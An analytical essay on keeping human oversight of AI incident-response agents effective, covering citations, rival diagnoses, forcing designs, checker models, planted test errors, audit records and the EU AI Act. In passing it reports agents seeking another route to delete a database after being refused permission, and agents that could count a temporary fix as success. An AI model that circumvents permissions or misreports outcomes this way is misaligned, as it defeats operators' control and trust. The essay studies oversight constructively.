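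Anthropic acknowledges that Claude isn't always right the first time but gives no error rate. Anthropic's agent writes lessons after incidents and reads them before each new investigation. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own feedback, because doing so can lead it to adopt bad solutions.

Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents by themselves. He worries about an incident they can't fix, where they keep trying and make it worse before anyone calls in engineers. The engineers would then have to understand both the original failure and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

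Google has safeguards against some of this. Before its agent acts, separate software does a trial run, checks for conflicting actions, and sends riskier requests to a person. Engineers can also pause all the agents at once. If the agent can't find a cause, it calls a person, but this doesn't cover cases where it is confident in a wrong diagnosis. After acting, the agent waits to see whether the alert clears. In the checkout example, a restart would clear the alert for perhaps half an hour, so the agent could count the restart as a success unless it waited longer than that.

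*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives rough estimates of the trade-off between speed and human review, based on a simulation of 73 cyberattacks over two days. When a simulated person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the model could isolate a suspect or close an alert on its own if confident enough, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the team contained only 17 attacks. Two of the model's 16 actions a day were against harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. The median covers only contained attacks, so a company that looked at nothing else would miss the attacks the model wrongly dismissed and think the automatic system was clearly better.

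### Wrong diagnoses with no record of what happened next

*KRCA* (2026), published by the video company Kuaishou, reports on an agent in live use there that handles more than 2,000 alerts a day. Engineers later established the true cause of 483 emergency incidents that occurred over about six months. The agent had correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of them, so it was wrong, at least in part, in about 87.

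The paper also reports a user satisfaction score of 74 on a scale from −100 to 100, but not what the engineers did in those 87 incidents. They may have rejected nearly every wrong diagnosis, perhaps after checking the evidence, or followed most of them and lost time. Either would be consistent with the reported accuracy and satisfaction score. The studies from AWS, Google and Anthropic also don't report what engineers did with wrong diagnoses, and they give no error rate. Kuaishou's engineers already know which diagnoses were wrong, so they would only need to add whether the person on call accepted each one.

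## How can citations be designed and tested so that operators catch wrong advice?

A citation protects a service only if it helps an operator stop a wrong action. The operator has to check the recommendation, recognise the error and intervene before the action does damage. A team can therefore measure oversight as

share of wrong recommendations stopped = P(checked | wrong) × P(error recognised | checked) × P(stopped in time | recognised)

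Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Operators check 30% of the wrong ones, recognise the error in 80% of those, and act in time to stop 90% of the errors they recognise. They stop 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 21.6% of the wrong recommendations, or about 11, and the other 39 go through.

A citation may make an error easier to find for operators who open it, but seeing the link may also lead others to decide they don't need to check the advice.

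| | Checked | Recognised | In time | Stopped, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Citation that raises trust | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Same citation, without the fall in checking | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 13 |
| Design that doubles checking | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22 |

In the second row, the citation is excellent for operators who use it, but operators overall stop fewer wrong actions. If the checking rate fell below 24%, even perfect recognition of wrong advice couldn't make up for the missed checks.

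To get real values, a team should count only wrong recommendations, because operators may check more often when something looks odd. It should also record what operators checked, since reading only the restart instruction wouldn't reveal the error in the checkout example. The measure doesn't account for good advice that operators refuse or delay, so an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

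Small design choices can also affect whether operators catch wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen with one button for "approve" and a compulsory comment box for "deny" is badly designed because it makes wrong advice harder to reject than to accept.

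### Putting the deciding fact beside the citation

Software could look up the 14:00 release that the checkout operator needs to know about. Somebody first has to write the runbook's conditions in a form that a program can test, such as "no release of the checkout service in the past 60 minutes". When the agent proposes a restart, the program runs the matching queries and shows each result beside the runbook link, with a link to the evidence.

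| What the program checks | What it finds at 14:20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is cache memory above 95%? | 97% | Condition met |
| Has an hour passed since the last release? | Release at 14:00 | Condition not met |
| Has anyone tested the restart command since the servers last changed? | Tested in February; half the servers replaced last month | Out of date |
| Did a restart fix similar incidents that followed a release? | In one of three | Weak precedent |

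An operator can read this in a few seconds, which matters if people weigh the effort of checking before they decide whether to do it. The program should test the conditions again just before the restart, since a colleague might release something in the meantime. If it can't reach the release history, it should show "unknown" and never "met".

For the third row, the program needs the test date of the exact version the agent read, and the runbook link should open that version. The program should warn only about changes that affect the cited step, or most pages will carry a warning and operators will stop reading the warnings.

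For the last row, the system should run a second search for incidents with the same symptoms in which a restart failed or another action worked, and show whether the problem came back within a day. If it searches only for incidents in which a restart worked, restarts will look good whatever their overall record. Counts are more useful than single examples, because a system that always has to show one contrary case will find one even when the recommendation is sound.

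The evidence for this kind of display is mostly indirect, and making evidence visible doesn't always help. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online volunteers made tutoring decisions with an AI's help. Wrong suggestions led people into error in every format, and highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. But highlighting only marks text people can already see, while the release time is a new fact that contradicts the recommendation.

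More seriously, the program tests only the conditions somebody wrote down. If the runbook's author had never thought of releases, the operator would see that the cache was full and the condition was met, which would give them more reason to approve the restart than a bare link would. A general rule for every restart, such as "show all changes to this service in the past two hours", would cover many such gaps. A team could also have the program block the action when a condition fails, like a "never" rule in a permission policy, with an override for emergencies.

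Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, tested a related safeguard for planning responses to cyberattacks. Their system generates three candidate actions, and the model predicts how many more steps recovery would take after each. The system then measures how well the predictions agree:

consistency = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here *N* is the number of candidates, *Tᵢ* is the prediction for candidate *i*, *T̄* is the average prediction and *β* is 0.9. Predictions of 4, 4 and 4 steps give a consistency of 1, while 4, 4 and 5 give 0.82. If the result is 0.9 or lower, the AI withholds its recommendation, collects feedback, for example by trying the action on a "digital twin" (a working copy of the system), and then generates new candidates.

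The researchers set that threshold using 100 cases in which the model's preferred action would not have brought recovery closer. They prove that the system lets through at most 5% of such actions, compared with 78% for the operators in the example. The proof applies only to new incidents that resemble the 100 cases. In tests on 25 recorded attacks, holding back cut the share of useless actions from 6% to 2%, a smaller reduction than one might expect from the proof. About half of the requests for feedback were unnecessary.

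A model can also be consistently wrong. Three proposals to restart the cache, all with the same predicted recovery time, would score a perfect 1. A trial restart on a digital twin would expose the mistake only if the twin ran the new release under realistic traffic for more than half an hour.

### Showing rival diagnoses

An operator who sees a single diagnosis has to think of the alternatives unaided. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built a system that keeps several diagnoses open and shows the case for and against each. A coordinating model proposes hypotheses and breaks each one into claims that the data could confirm or refute. Specialised agents then examine the data and judge whether it supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. Each hypothesis gets a score:

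score = supporting verdicts − contradicting verdicts, added up over all its claims

In the checkout incident, one hypothesis is that heavy traffic filled the cache. If so, requests should have risen first, and memory should have started climbing before 14:00. Neither happened, so this hypothesis scores −2. The rival hypothesis is that the release filled the cache. It scores one point because memory did start climbing at 14:00. It also implies that the new code never clears its data. Suppose nobody has checked this yet. The release hypothesis then leads 1 to −2, and the operator can settle the remaining question.

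The system ends each investigation as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence. Even when an investigation stalls, the operator gets a leading hypothesis, the alternatives, the conflicting evidence and a suggested next check. The scores only rank the hypotheses, as the researchers acknowledge, and aren't probabilities. They could also favour the leading hypothesis, because each round of investigation centres on it and gives it more chances to collect support.

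Bi and colleagues ran the system on 66 real incidents from a large data center and compared it with a version that lacked this structure. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the diagnoses against engineers' written accounts and separately scored the record of the reasoning.

| | With rival diagnoses and verdicts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the diagnosis | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Score for the reasoning record | 50.5 | 44.0 |
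| Incidents marked as resolved | 61 | 65 |
| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |

The improvement is modest and adds over two minutes per incident. The system was also less cautious than its design suggests. It marked 61 of the 66 incidents as resolved with an average diagnosis score below 60, so operators can't assume a diagnosis is correct because the incident is marked resolved.

It isn't clear that the rival hypotheses caused the improvement. A test on ten incidents removed one component at a time. Without rival hypotheses, the diagnosis score rose slightly, from 53.6 to 55.8. Without the links from findings to evidence, the score for the reasoning record fell from 53.8 to 35.4. Raising the limit from two hypotheses to four lengthened the average investigation from about seven and a half minutes to 20. The sample is small, but the results support evidence links more than rival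 hypotheses.

The best reason to show operators rival explanations is that these can help them decide what to check before acting. In one incident, a surge of connections came with heavy load and signs of disk trouble. The simpler version of the system named the disks as the cause and marked the case as resolved. The full system marked it as stalled. Its leading explanation was that the connections had overwhelmed the application, but it kept two alternatives open and named a check that would help decide between them. An operator given the simpler version's report would probably start working on the disks without making that check first.

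No operators took part in this test, and the results of an experiment with people are discouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose well above the baseline on the 46 questions the model got right but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 it got wrong. A list of possible answers can help only if it includes the right one and people have some way to identify it. *JustDiag!* at least supplies evidence for and against each candidate, whereas people in the experiment saw only the two answers.

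### Asking for the operator's view first

Medicine and aviation have long used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a quick judgement to make somebody think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic time-outs as examples. With an AI agent, the simplest version is to hide the recommendation until the operator writes down a diagnosis.

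*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of this. The 199 participants in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

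When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three forcing designs. People picked the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the advice at once, 27% with the forcing designs, and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

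Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI advice in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 physicians worked on difficult cases with an AI. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher. But the AI scored well on these cases by itself, so the trial provides little evidence about how to catch an AI's mistakes.

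In the same trial, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI, which was instructed to form an independent opinion before considering them. Even so, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the checkout operator types "probably the cache" and the agent can read it, the agent may simply agree. The software should save the operator's view but hide it from the agent until the agent has finished its own diagnosis.

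Committing first also takes time. Physicians who went first spent 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for the others, though that difference could be chance. During an incident, customers have to wait through any delay too. Suppose committing first adds two minutes to each of the 1,000 recommendations and raises the share of wrong ones that operators check from 30% to 50%. Operators would stop 18 wrong actions instead of 11, but the extra delay would total 33 hours, or more than four and a half hours for each additional wrong action stopped. That much delay isn't worth it to avoid half an hour of slow checkout, but it may be to avoid losing orders.

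Operators can sometimes write down a first view without delaying the response, because the agent is still investigating. The Kiro agent took 13 minutes in its main example, which is long enough to look at the graphs and write one line, but an agent that answers in 36 seconds doesn't leave enough time. Skipping the step whenever people are in a hurry would have a drawback, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found that time pressure made the AI's advice weigh more heavily in people's final judgements. A sensible compromise would be to require a first view only for actions that are hard to reverse.

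### A second model as checker

A checker model could examine every recommendation without getting tired, but whether it would notice a wrong one depends on how models treat evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured how models treat evidence in a closely related task. Language models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code, using notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were deliberately false, stating either that the code contained a safety check when it didn't (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). A model could refute either kind by reading the code it was given.

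The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the reportedly missing check and find it. False assurances, however, lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. The same pattern would be dangerous in the checkout incident. If the release log were out of date and a tool reported "no release in the past hour", the agent would have a reason to stop looking for a recent release.

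Liu and Gao then tried several remedies. The results below are for one DeepSeek model on flawed code with false assurances.

| Remedy | Accuracy before and after | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Print the cited line of code beside each note | No effect | Dropped |
| Describe assurances as claims to verify | 64% to 82% | Not significant on new code (38% to 45%) |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | Up 5 points | Not tested further |
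| Check each note in a separate call and list the refuted ones | 59% to 72% | Confirmed on new code (54% to 66%) |

The first row is the closest to a citation. The line that contradicted the note was printed right next to it, and the model still didn't use it. Committing first did little against false assurances, although it helped the model make better use of true notes. These results are about models, so they don't predict how engineers would behave, but they suggest that provenance alone won't make an agent sceptical of its own tools.

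Separate checking worked best, but a second model, Qwen-plus, improved by only 6 points, which could be due to chance. Showing the refuted notes also worked better than silently removing them. An incident tool could show them by displaying "the agent assumed no recent release; the release history shows one at 14:00".

Checkers can also wrongly refute true warnings. When asked directly, the DeepSeek model refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, but it also refuted 45% of the true warnings. A checker that can delete warnings could therefore remove the checkout runbook's warning about releases. It should be able to add objections for the operator to read, but not change or remove existing warnings.

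The checker also needs access to the live system. In the code study, the model had all the information needed to refute a false note, but a checker that sees only the restart recommendation, the runbook passage and the March report would find that they agree. It should run its own queries, starting from a question such as "what would make a restart the wrong action here?"

Even then, two models may share a mistake if both learned that a full cache calls for a restart. The checker's approval can also reassure operators, so that they check less. Suppose the checker stops half of the 50 wrong recommendations, and operators check only 15% of the other 25 because these are marked "verified by a second model". The checker would stop 25 and the operators about three, for a total of 28 instead of 11. That is a clear improvement, but nearly all of it comes from the checker, and the company should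 say so.

### A trial that isolates the effect of citations

A company could test the effect of citations by giving on-call engineers simulated incidents and varying only the links. Every engineer would see the same recommendations and written explanations, but each recommendation would be randomly assigned no citations, links to runbooks and past incidents, or links to live measurements. The simulation would need working dashboards and a release history, so that engineers without links could still find errors in the recommendations. It would also need a clock, with losses that grow while the service is down.

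The kinds of wrong advice in a trial matter as much as the number. Document links should help when the agent misquotes a runbook, and evidence links should help when it misreads a graph. Both may fail when the agent reports a real symptom but cites a genuine runbook that doesn't apply. A trial with only misquotations would overstate the value of document links. The researchers should include all three kinds of error, in the proportions the agent makes them in practice, and report the results for each separately.

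*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a useful model for such tests. Thirteen physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, with or without an AI's suggestions. Other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing whether the AI's suggestions had been shown. In the consultations without suggestions, the AI still ran, but its output was hidden from the physician. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 56% of physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 39% of those who couldn't. Most of this agreement would apparently have happened anyway, but it would have looked like over-reliance without the hidden comparison. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

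Another way to tell whether advice influenced an answer or just happened to match it is to record people's answers before and after they see the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this, and defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations for which a person switches to the AI's answer. But comparing the groups is cleaner for a trial of citations, because asking for a first answer is itself a forcing design and the trial would then be testing both that and the citations.

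*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking whether people verify an AI's output as well as whether they accept it. In this trial, the software would log which links and dashboards the engineer opened, and when. An interview after each incident would establish what the engineer had noticed. The logs, interviews and decision times would together give separate estimates of the three factors in the oversight measure. The company would then know whether a citation failed because nobody opened it or because it didn't help those who did.

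Such a trial would need to be fairly large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 70% to 50% takes about 90 decisions on wrong advice in each of the three groups, or 270 in total. If each engineer handled ten incidents, two of them with wrong advice, the trial would need 135 engineers. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 530 engineers. The researchers could save money by making half the advice wrong, but engineers would soon become suspicious and check far more than they do at work.

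### Planting errors in daily work

Engineers know when they are in a trial, so a company also needs to test them in ordinary work. It can occasionally put a wrong recommendation in the queue and see whether the operator approves it. This is safe only if approval has no effect, so the software should give each planted recommendation a tag the operator can't see and connect its "approve" button to a dummy system with no access to the live one. As soon as the operator decides, the screen should reveal the test and show the agent's real recommendation.

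A planted error still takes up a minute or two of an operator's time, so a team shouldn't use one during a serious incident or for an action that can't wait. It could plant errors in minor tickets or in replays of old incidents during quiet shifts, though these tests will show less about how people behave under pressure. Operators should know that tests happen but not when. Managers should see results for the team and leave individual scores out of performance reviews, or operators will refuse good advice to protect themselves. The team results should also include the share of good recommendations that operators refuse.

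The agent's own past mistakes, such as the checkout restart, make the best planted errors because invented ones are often too obvious. Operators should face some of these tests in their first weeks with the agent, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later.

If a team plants 40 errors over several months and its operators stop nine, the estimated catch rate is 22%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 38%. That range is too wide to compare two citation designs, but it is enough to show that the approval gate lets most wrong actions through. Operators who know that some recommendations are fake will probably also check more of the real ones, so the tests may change the behavior they measure. If that extra checking fades when the tests stop, the team has a good reason to keep running them.

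## What is the record worth after the incident, for review, accountability and the law?

The checkout operator has a few minutes to decide on the restart while customers wait. A colleague who reviews the incident two days later has hours, and already knows that checkout slowed down again at 14:55. The reviewer can't stop the restart, but can find out why it looked right and keep it from happening again. A log that is too long for the operator to read at 14:20 may give the reviewer the detail needed to do this.

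### What a usable record has to hold

A list of citations is a poor record because the cited documents can change. If somebody corrects the runbook the day after the incident, a reviewer who follows the link will read the corrected page and wonder how the operator missed a warning that was added only afterwards.

| What to keep | In the checkout example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
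| Retrieved text, with the document's version | The restart instruction as it stood at 14:20 | The reviewer reads a later version |
| Everything else in the prompt | The payments runbook, any stored lessons | Nobody can tell whether the model had the warning |
| Queries with their time ranges and results | Cache memory at 97% | The monitoring system has deleted the data by the time someone repeats the query |
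| Versions of the model, prompt and search settings | The agent as it was that afternoon | A replay tests a different agent |
| The approval screen | Two citations and no release time | The reviewer assumes the operator saw more |
| Who approved, when, and what they opened | One engineer, 14:25, no links opened | Nobody knows whether the citations played any part |
| What ran and what followed | Restart at 14:25, slow again at 14:55 | The restart goes into the archive as a success |

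The software around the model should write this record, not the model. Neither the agent nor anyone whose decisions the record covers should be able to edit it. Even a complete record won't show why the model preferred a restart, but it preserves the exact prompt an engineer needs for a removal test.

### From a failed restart to a better runbook

The same two citations could have come from four different failures, each with its own repair.

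| What the reviewer finds | What to repair |
|---|---|
| The runbook had no warning about releases | The runbook |
| The runbook had the warning, but the search didn't retrieve it | The way the software splits or searches documents |
| The warning was in the prompt, and the model recommended a restart anyway | The agent's instructions, or the choice of model |
| The screen showed the 14:00 release, and the operator approved anyway | The screen, the training or the workload |

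Without the prompt and the screen, a team will probably edit the runbook, because that is the part it can see. In the second case, the new warning could get lost the same way the old one did.

A good record also helps reviewers find other incidents with the same fault. Suppose the shop searches it for every restart since January that was based on this passage and finds 14. After five of them, the cache filled again within two hours. Nobody had reviewed those five, because checkout had recovered and the tickets were closed. Teams that review only visible failures will miss cases like these, so they should also review a random sample of apparent successes.

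If the reviewer confirms that faulty releases caused those five incidents, the team should note in the archive that the restart gave only temporary relief. Otherwise the next search will return all five as precedents for restarting. An agent can draft the runbook edit, as the one at Amazon Web Services did, and the team can then replay all 14 incidents with the new text. The recommendation should change for those five and stay the same for the other nine.

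### Tracing an incident to a policy clause

After an incident, reviewers also ask whether the organisation's rules were good enough. Oh, Yong and colleagues built a system that links log entries to clauses in a security policy (*Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping*, 2026). They tested it on a simulated attack in which someone guesses passwords until one works.

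An ordinary script first turns the Windows logs into a table, so the model gets the same evidence on every run. GPT-4o then looks for a pattern, here several failed logins followed by a successful one, and matches it to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The system retrieves the relevant clauses from the organisation's policy and from a baseline of good practice, and the model compares them. Each gap it reports comes with the log evidence, the policy excerpts and a confidence rating, so a reviewer can check the gap against both the logs and the policy.

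The system found that the policy allowed too many failed logins before locking an account and required password changes too rarely. The first finding follows directly from the attack, but the second is questionable because the US standards agency NIST has advised against routine forced password changes since 2017. A reviewer could correctly trace this finding to a baseline clause and still get outdated advice, as an operator can with an old runbook.

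The test is only a demonstration covering one attack and one model. Oh and colleagues did not measure accuracy or compare the system's speed with an analyst's, and they acknowledge that results can vary between runs. The test included no incident in which the policy was adequate, so it can't show how often the system would report a gap that isn't there.

### Can permissions and audit trails replace approvals?

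Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks companies rely too much on approvals. In June 2026 he told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He would keep human approval for cases that really need it, but wouldn't rely on it at high speed and volume. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* relays the interview.

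Brandwine calls his alternative "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, including an outage caused by a script the agent wrote. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that the agent acted on behalf of Eric, not that Eric acted. Three layers of permissions limit the damage. Fixed rules ban destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and software generates narrower limits for each task.

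His evidence for the decline is mainly an analogy with nurses who stop responding to false alarms. The analogy is reasonable, but approval fatigue is hard to demonstrate with agents, and in Yan's experiment the people asked to approve every action blocked the most overreach.

Identities and audit trails can prevent harm only indirectly, by making people more careful or by leading to repairs. By the time anyone reads in a log that the agent deleted a database on Eric's behalf, the database is gone. Permissions can block an action before it runs, but Brandwine describes agents that look for another way to delete a database when they are refused permission. He says that explaining the reason for the refusal gives "dramatically better results", though The Next Web reports no figures.

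However, permissions would not have stopped the cache restart in the checkout example. Any agent assigned to fix a slow checkout would need permission to restart a cache. Permissions are best at containing drastic actions, and this was a routine action taken for the wrong reason. To stop it, the permission would have to depend on the facts of the incident, such as the time of the last release.

Amazon also has money at stake. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that human approval slows down the large fleets of agents that Amazon wants its customers to run. According to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, the company sells a developer agent, a security agent and a recruiting agent that interviews candidates with no person involved. Hembree doesn't think this financial interest makes Brandwine wrong, and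 neither do I, but it is a good reason to ask Amazon for numbers, such as how many harmful actions its permissions block and how many its human reviewers used to catch.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on records and oversight for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 13 requires that deployers (the organisations using the systems) can interpret the output and receive instructions covering the system's limitations and logs. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

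Under *Article 14*, on human oversight, the provider (usually the system's developer) must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and detect malfunctions. The system must also let them reject its output or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Making operators aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In Skitka's flight simulations, telling students that they must check every instruction made no detectable difference. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The deployer decides how many approvals one tired engineer handles in a night, even if the provider has added a warning to the manual.

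Article 12's logging rule is also general. It doesn't mention document versions or approval screens, so a system could probably comply even if a reviewer couldn't reconstruct what the operator saw.

### When would an incident agent count as high-risk?

Most incident agents would not fall under the relevant heading in the Act, which covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all be met. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must help manage or operate one of these kinds of infrastructure, and the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity".

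An ordinary online shop would fail the third condition. A large cloud provider might meet it, but its incident agent would usually fail the first. In the European Commission's draft examples, AI for managing trouble tickets has no direct safety function, while AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data center does. The draft also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. An agent that supervised the fire-alarm controller would probably count, because the draft treats supervising a safety system as a safety function.

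The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law of July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The amended articles, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as service efficiency and automation, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that restarts servers for an emergency-call network is hard to classify, because it looks like a trouble-ticket tool but a wrong restart could lead to deaths. The Commission drafted the examples in its guidelines before the new wording became law, and the guidelines were still a draft in September.

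The draft also covers operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. One example is a tool that warns an electricity grid's control room of a likely outage. The Commission doesn't consider it high-risk, partly because it only informs the operator, and a wrong warning doesn't itself cause an outage. That reasoning is sound for false alarms, but less convincing when the tool fails to predict an outage or a mistaken warning leads the operator to switch the wrong load. The draft does classify a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, so a small difference in purpose can change the classification.

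The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because having a human operator helps exempt the tool from the rules meant to make human oversight work. If operators tend to follow wrong advice, their presence is a poor reason to regard the advice as harmless.

Even agents that count as high-risk have no such duties yet, because the July 2026 law delayed those duties, as the Commission had proposed in November 2025.

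| Systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 12 to 14 are in Section 2, so the new law delays them without rewording them. McCann FitzGerald adds that listed systems in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, and it isn't clear whether that alone would count as a significant change.

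Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Article 4 does apply to the checkout shop. It requires every deployer to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking into account how they use it. The July law weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

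### Who gets the blame?

Suppose the shop's log records the decision in a single line, with the engineer's name, the word "approved" and the time. A manager who reads it after the second slowdown will naturally ask why the engineer approved a restart 25 minutes after a release. The manager knows about the release and the second slowdown, but the engineer was looking at a screen that showed two accurate citations and didn't mention the release.

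The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a machine's error as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. TechBrief's *From Coders to Warehouse Workers* reports that the writer Cory Doctorow applies the term to programmers who must catch nearly invisible errors in AI-written code under severe time pressure. IBM has similarly warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web.

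Citations can make this worse. A company can say that the engineer had the sources and should have read them, even if the sources supported the restart. In its account of the outdated wiki page, Amazon refers to user error but doesn't say whether the engineer could see how old the page was. Last Week in AWS, a publication that follows Amazon's cloud business, accuses the company of working harder to defend its AI's reputation than its engineers'.

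A missing record can also harm workers. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver could not establish from the vehicle's records whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. For incident agents, I would make an exception for an operator who had the deciding fact on the screen, had time to read it and was free to refuse the recommendation.

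A team can test whether the operator had a fair chance to catch the mistake. It can show the saved screen to ten other engineers, mixed in with other requests and with the same time limit, without telling them what happened. If eight of them approve the restart, the company should fix the screen, because replacing the operator would change little. If only one does, it makes sense to ask the operator about that night, including how long the shift had lasted and how many alerts had come before.

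The record needed for this includes what each operator opened and for how long, so it also tracks in detail how people work. If managers use it to assign blame, operators will learn to open every link before they approve, whether or not they read anything. The record would then seem to show careful checking in every incident, and the team would lose its best evidence of whether anyone checks.
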